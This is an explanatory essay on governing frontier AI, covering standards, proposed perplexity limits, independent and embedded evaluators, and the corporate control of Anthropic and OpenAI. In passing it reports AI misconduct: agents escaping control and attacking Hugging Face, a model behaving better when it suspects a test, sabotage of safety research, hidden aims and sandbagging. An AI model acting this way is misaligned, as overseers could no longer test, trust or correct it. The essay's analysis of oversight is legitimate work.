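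No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose AI models, so the EU uses a Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it in about ten months, with comments from roughly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A developer can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, but signing doesn't create the formal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

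The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. A signatory must assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, test its models, in many cases let outside evaluators examine them, and report serious incidents. It also promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This promise covers the most important decisions, but the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

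The Act gives the code some weight. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

### What the other AI standards require

Most existing AI standards tell a company how to manage itself, and say little about what its models may do.

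ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI. To meet it, a company must adopt a policy, assign clear responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct problems. It chooses from 38 controls and explains any it leaves out. An outside auditor can then certify the company, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. A certified company can train a model of any ability, provided it follows its own procedures.

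The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It suggests how a company can govern, identify, measure and manage risks, but sets no pass mark. The framework can still have legal effects. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially followed NIST's guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with developers and writes further voluntary guidance.

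The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes reports on safety methods. One report describes how to test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Testers have novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how often each group succeeds. According to the report, developers specify in advance, in their own safety frameworks, which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, so the forum does not set a common limit even though it gives them a common method of testing.

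AIUC-1 comes closest to a rule about behaviour. A company must assign responsibility and plan for incidents, and it must also submit its AI agent to outside tests for harmful answers, invented facts, leaked data and unsafe use of other software. But the standard applies to a finished product, so it doesn't cover a developer's decision to train a more capable model.

| Document | What the company must do | Limit on the model | How it gains force |
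|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assess risks, test models, report incidents | Set by the developer | EU law, for companies that sign |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run and audit a management system | None | Certification and contracts |
| NIST's framework | Nothing, as it only makes suggestions | None | Some state laws and contracts |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Nothing, as they only give advice | Set by the developer | Members' own choice |
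| AIUC-1 | Keep safeguards and undergo regular tests | Must do well enough in tests of the product | AIUC's insurance and customers |

Management standards are popular partly because they don't go out of date when a new model appears, and partly because they are easier to agree on. A committee can agree that every developer should have a risk limit much sooner than it can agree on what the limit should be.

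### Can developers share a speed limit?

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed the kind of standard that was missing, a common limit on the models themselves. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The typical probability, measured by the geometric mean, is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, also called the loss:

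loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

In the example, the loss is about 1.39. Developers calculate loss for the model that comes out of pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could therefore apply to a model long before its release, and to one that never leaves the company.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluator METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. Some of this acceleration may be an illusion because the test set was small.

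*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One example was a successor to the current monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning.

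Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported limiting how far AI can surpass human intelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their post left out most of what would make such a limit an enforceable standard. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

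Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it would make a poor limit because it ignores everything a model learns after pre-training and developers could easily game it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the first objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

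| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. If a limit covered only pre-training, developers would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), summarizing Kaplan's argument, notes that developers could also spend the waiting time looking for better training methods.

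Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading developers, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result will transfer, and developers would probably put more effort into other methods once the limit stopped them from improving pre-training.

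A company could game the measure by changing how its model splits text into tokens. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 9. A model that splits it into 10 tokens has an average loss of 0.90, while an equally good model that splits it into 12 has an average loss of 0.75. If the rule set a minimum average loss of 0.80, only the second model would break it, and its developer could comply by switching to longer tokens. The problem already affects comparisons, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim.

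Averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens, on an agreed test text, would fix that. But a developer could still keep certain material out of pre-training so that the raw model scored badly, then teach it that material later. And if the model were secret, only its developer could run the test.

The same trouble affects limits on computing power, which the EU uses to decide which models need the strictest rules. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such laws assumed larger pre-training runs would remain the main route to more capable AI. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the same amount of computing yields different gains depending on the kind of training. Perplexity at least reflects gains in pre-training efficiency, which a count of computing power does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares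 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it useful partly for this reason, despite its faults.

Kaplan would instead use several measures, including a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures answer the objection that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. But a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests, and some of Anthropic's own tests have already stopped registering progress.

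The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Both want to tie further progress to better monitoring. But neither has a measurement as good as the boiler code's. Pressure bursts boilers, and a manufacturer can't change it by choosing a different gauge. Perplexity and test scores are indirect signs of what a model could do, and nobody has shown at what value of either a model becomes too dangerous to build.

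### Who controls the committee?

Developers have information needed to write a standard for frontier AI. METR could analyse the acceleration in OpenAI's models only because OpenAI released the data, and Kaplan could test the proposal against Claude because Anthropic had the scores. A committee without developers might choose a limit that was easy to evade or impossible to measure. Developers' agreement also makes a standard more likely to spread, as happened with the boiler code when manufacturers campaigned for it.

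The people who write a standard can use it against the public or a competitor. In the early 1970s a small company called Hydrolevel was selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. The vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the boiler code worked for the leading maker of such devices and helped draft a letter asking how the code applied to devices like Hydrolevel's. The chair, who worked for the Hartford boiler insurer, wrote a reply that cast doubt on their safety. The rival's sales staff then showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under competition law.

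The European AI standards raise similar worries. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the roughly 140 members of the main committee came from companies or consultancies. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A majority of seats doesn't prove that companies weakened the standards, but outsiders can't easily judge whether they did if they can't see who proposed which change.

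Consensus makes it harder for one company to dictate the rules, but it also lets a determined minority delay them. AIUC can update its standard every few months because it doesn't need a vote of national bodies, though it earns money from the companies it certifies. As a compromise, the EU had independent experts write its Code of Practice, and companies could comment but not vote. This process produced rules for frontier models in less than a third of the time the harmonised standards have taken.

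A committee that sets a clear limit still can't make a developer accept it when a competitor is about to overtake. Pachocki recognised this in September, two months before proposing the perplexity limit. As a remedy, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes turning developers' voluntary frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

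## Independent evaluators and who pays them

A safety standard restrains a developer only if somebody checks whether the developer meets it. An independent evaluator gets access to the developer's models or records. It runs tests, reads documents or interviews staff, and reports what it finds. A bad report may lead to a delayed release, a higher insurance premium or a lawsuit, but somebody other than the evaluator usually decides whether to take those steps.

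### What different kinds of access reveal

Anyone with an account can test whether a released model gives dangerous advice and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. But these testers see only what customers see. Filters may block a request before the model answers, and the developer may hide the model's full written reasoning. By the time a model is released, the company has finished training it and may have used it internally for months.

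Evaluators with access to an unreleased model can find problems while the developer still has time to fix them. OpenAI has supported such testing since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For its o3 model, it gave outsiders early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates for release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists the testers as the British and American government institutes and the private organisations METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. By comparing checkpoints, evaluators may be able to tell when in training a problematic behaviour appeared.

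A model may behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested. In October 2026 Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon misbehaved much less often than earlier models, but it also remarked more often that it might be in a test, so Apollo was less confident that its behaviour had really improved. In one case it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", meaning its written reasoning. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, so those tests could no longer show the limits of that ability.

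Internal records show how a model behaves during ordinary work, outside of tests. Evaluators can use monitoring alerts, training data and incident reports to check whether safeguards work and whether the company follows its own rules. Employees can point to problems missing from the records. For example, testing the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't show how OpenAI lost control of its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. METR could investigate the loss of control because OpenAI brought it in.

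METR had already tried this kind of access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. The companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and gave it unpublished information. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they would have to take far more on trust from the companies if no outsider had seen the evidence.

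### Why it matters who pays

An evaluator that earned $2 million a year from each of five developers would lose a fifth of its income if a harsh report drove one of them away, and the other four might notice. It would lose nothing by writing a lenient report unless somebody found out. It could protect its income without lying, by choosing an easier test or agreeing not to look at a sensitive project.

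An evaluator that works for free can have a conflict of interest similar to a paid evaluator's, because it needs the developer's permission to do further evaluations. Government funding removes an evaluator's financial dependence on the developer, but the evaluator still needs that permission unless the law also gives it a right of access.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on such conflicts comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

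Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

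The researchers heard that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. Plants under the ordinary system paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors about $900 per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.

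In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for 20 percent of readings |
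| False reports that a plant met the standard | 29 percent | About 6 percent |

Under the ordinary system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

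Plants under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than in the other group, a modest difference compared with the normal variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator, which could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off, kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

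Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, for example, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor would have a reason to skip it.

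The lesson applies only partly to AI. Competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model is deceptive, whereas pollution readings taken with the same instrument should be similar. A back-check on an AI evaluation would therefore have to look for skipped tests and unsupported conclusions as well as different results. Random assignment would also be awkward because there are so few qualified evaluators and each has its own speciality. Developers could more easily adopt central payment by contributing to a fund that someone else controlled.

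### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Many pension funds and other investors relied on the grades, and some could buy only highly rated securities. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could go to another. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

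The agencies also made honest mistakes, especially about how far house prices could fall nationwide. But two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that the payments mattered. One compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

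The US government officially recognised the leading agencies, but this didn't prevent the failure. Recognition even helped the agencies sell their services, because financial rules referred to their ratings.

### Testing frontier models in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and funded by taxpayers, so developers can't threaten its income. But it depends on agreements with developers to see their unreleased models, and it has no legal power to stop a release. METR, a nonprofit that relies mainly on donations, also needs developers' cooperation to examine anything they haven't released.

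Evaluators have still published findings that were uncomfortable for developers. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up its development of new models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close developers were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new laws.

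After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas for evaluators to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This can stop criminals from exploiting an unfixed weakness, but it can also delay bad news until after a release.

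### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) linked the dismissals to people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

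Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had followed the company's working norms at the time, and they denied being the source of a press leak. They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. They argued that nobody would know what was allowed if conduct that was normal one month could get people fired the next.

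OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company didn't say what the information was.

The disagreement centres on METR. Korbak had been its technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

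Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages or the exact rule. A developer has good reasons to protect some information even from a trusted evaluator, since details of a model or a security flaw would be valuable to rivals and hackers. OpenAI may have enforced a genuine rule and still frightened employees who had done nothing wrong. Either way, an evaluator can lose useful evidence, because employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less.

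### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements for staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, which outside testers have rarely been able to examine. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

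| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
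| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |

The evaluators' independence varies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI will provide computing power, equipment and desks. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

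OpenAI keeps considerable control over what the evaluators see. Each member of Transluce's team needs its approval, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often, and it lets readers see what access the evaluators lacked.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also lets it ask for confidential information to be cut from the evaluators' reports, but it cannot ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

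Access to employees is the most disputed point. If someone who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who has noticed something worrying is unlikely to report it if the evaluator has to involve the employer first, especially after the October dismissals.

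OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers the four organisations good choices and the work valuable, but doesn't think the programme keeps Altman's promise.

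The programme lacks some safeguards that the reformed audits in Gujarat had. OpenAI chose the evaluators, and no one is responsible for repeating a sample of their work. The field is also small, and people move between its organisations. Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer one day may hesitate to offend it, although OpenAI's rules for the pilots cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

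The programme's evaluators do not have to rely only on tests that a model might recognise. METR will study records of how a model behaved during training, and Apollo will look for misbehaviour during internal use. This is one advantage over Gujarat's ordinary system, in which auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its filters just for the day.

### Private regulators with a public licence

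In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose turning private oversight into a regulated industry. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but that if companies write the rules instead, voters cannot remove the people who decide how much risk is acceptable.

Under their proposal, a government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. It would then license private regulators that could show they were able to achieve those results. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulator would write detailed rules, monitor the company and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators and could take away their licences.

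In an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the government sets the public goals that private regulators must achieve, so the regulators compete instead to supervise companies more cheaply or with less disruption. They might, for example, invent software that checks an AI system automatically. A private regulator could also get licences in many countries, so a developer wouldn't need a different supervisor in each.

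Letting developers choose their regulator brings back the problem of the rating agencies, since developers could look for the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this through licensing and audits. The Gujarat case shows that threatening to remove a licence achieves little if nobody checks the work. The government would therefore need something like back-checks, which require some of the technical knowledge it was hoping to get from the regulators.

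Results are also hard to measure when the danger is a rare catastrophe. A government can count fraudulent transactions every month, but an unsupervised developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. A useless regulator could therefore have a perfect record for a decade. The government would have to judge private regulators by near misses and the quality of their methods. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every situation.

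### Certification in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that meet a high standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over what users do with their models. A theft victim, for example, couldn't win damages from a certified developer because the thief had used its model to plan the crime.

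Ball would certify whole companies instead of individual models, because models change too often and legal definitions of a "frontier model" quickly go out of date. Certification could therefore cover internal models, research practices and security as well as products. A certifying body could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

The offer is worth most to a developer that expects to lose many lawsuits. A developer that expected to pay $250 million a year in damages for users' misuse would gain from certification that cost less. One that thought victims could rarely prove their claims would have less reason to join. Once a developer had joined, it would save nothing in damages by preventing more misuse than its certifier required. The certifier would have to replace the pressure from courts, so a lenient one could leave the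 public worse off than before.

The protection covers only misuse by users, so a developer whose own agents escaped from a test and attacked another company would still face ordinary liability. Ball also leaves consumer-protection and civil rights law in place.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposes this kind of bargain. ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that following federal rules shouldn't give a developer immunity or even a presumption that it isn't liable. ARI also points out that there is no independent private market for checking AI developers yet, and argues that the government should therefore do the work at first and hand it over gradually, if at all.

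### Acting on a bad report

None of OpenAI's four evaluators has said it can stop a release or a training run. They can only report what they find, and a developer that expects to gain billions from a new model may accept an embarrassing report. ARI therefore argues that no arrangement of private evaluators can replace a government's authority to act. The American nuclear industry's own inspectors had a similar problem at the Peach Bottom plant until the regulator closed it.

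Gujarat's auditors couldn't close a plant either, but pollution fell when they reported honestly, because the regulator could act on their reports. AI evaluators could have a similar effect through insurers and courts. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer until it fixed the weaknesses METR had found. A court could treat an ignored warning as evidence of carelessness, or appoint an evaluator to monitor compliance with an injunction.

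California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its four evaluators. Mills (2026) notes in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that it is unclear whether a voluntary programme will satisfy the attorney general, who wants a court order. If the state won, a judge could make parts of the programme compulsory, including access that OpenAI can currently refuse.

Courts and insurers can act only on findings they see, and the public versions of evaluators' reports will leave out some of the most important evidence. For example, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it to publish the results. It will send them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Unless a court or government obtains the full report, OpenAI's own directors will be the only people outside management who can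 act on it. A state could demand an evaluator's unedited report during a lawsuit, but developers that feared this might show evaluators less. An insurer could ask for the report as a condition of cover, if the developer wanted the cover enough to agree.

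## Investors, lenders and company boards

A developer's directors can act on a confidential warning that no court or insurer sees. They can delay a release or replace the chief executive. Investors and lenders have slower methods. Investors can refuse to buy shares, vote for different directors, or sue if the company misled them, and lenders can attach conditions to a loan.

Shareholder votes can change a board when every share counts equally. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, argued that the oil company was unprepared for a shift away from fossil fuels. Several of the largest fund managers agreed, and together they elected three new directors.

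A lender has more reason than a shareholder to dislike gambles. It gets back the same sum plus interest however valuable the borrower becomes, but it may lose a lot if the borrower goes bankrupt. A lender could demand a security audit before paying out each part of a loan. Some companies already have loans whose interest rate depends on whether they meet environmental targets, but the adjustment is often only about 0.05 percentage points. On a $10 billion loan that is $5 million a year, a small sum for a frontier developer. Lenders also want regular payments, so a long pause in development might worry them more than a risky training run.

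### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

This duty protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it does little to force them to. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so someone injured by one of Anthropic's models couldn't use it to sue. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Judges also accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it.

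Voting rights matter more. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 describes five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
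| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1 percent on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects most of the board | No |

Outside shareholders therefore can't do what Engine No. 1 did. Even if they all voted together, the founders could outvote them. The public's votes become decisive only if most of the founders can't agree, because the Class F votes are then split in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. The founders also own Class A shares worth roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so they keep control while bearing a much smaller share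 of the financial risk.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on Anthropic's founders. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described it as a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue a goal rather than to enrich anyone. The trust could at first choose one of five directors, and its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. The four current trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one trustee seat is empty.

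The trustees can remove the directors they chose, but they don't run the company, and even the board usually learns of the company's main decisions on risk after they are made. Critics have doubted that the Trust could survive a serious dispute. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule it. He also thinks the trustees are better suited to good corporate governance than to judging AI safety.

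This structure keeps impatient investors from forcing Anthropic to move faster, but it also keeps worried ones from slowing it down.

### OpenAI's board and its staff

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had full legal power to do this, and the investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A board that wants to stop a release needs enough staff support to keep the company running afterwards.

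In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors and can remove them. To satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that directors would consider only its mission, and not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own rules would allow it. On paper, that is a stronger power than Anthropic's trustees have, though the two OpenAI boards began with nearly the same members.

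OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Its lawyers were working on documents for the sale in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to change their agreement with it.

### Warning investors about extinction

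Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also describes warnings about Anthropic's internal use of its models. Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore sabotage that research, weaken the company's systems or corrupt the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at hiding their aims, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

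The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to a chart published with Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

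Securities law requires companies to tell investors the truth about important risks, but it doesn't limit those risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces it, does not approve the shares or vouch for the prospectus. If a company honestly describes a project that could end humanity, it may sell shares in that project.

Hiding problems from investors can be very expensive. If a prospectus is misleading about something important, buyers can claim the fall in the value of their shares, up to the offering price, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay unless they investigated properly. Anthropic's listing involved about 980 million shares at $83 each. If the company had hidden a serious loss of control over a model, and the news cut the price to $50, buyers could claim up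 to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total, which is more than 20 times Anthropic's copyright settlement.

A general warning about a risk doesn't always protect a company from shareholder lawsuits. Facebook told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, and shareholders alleged that it already knew this had happened. A federal appeals court let their lawsuit proceed in 2023. An AI developer that warns investors its models "could" escape its control has a similar reason to disclose any escapes that have already happened.

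But any money from such a suit goes to shareholders, and only if the share price falls. A developer that is honest with investors can take the same risk with the public's safety and owe its shareholders nothing. Shareholders could also sue over a sudden delay for safety reasons if the share price fell and the company had already planned the delay when it sold the shares.

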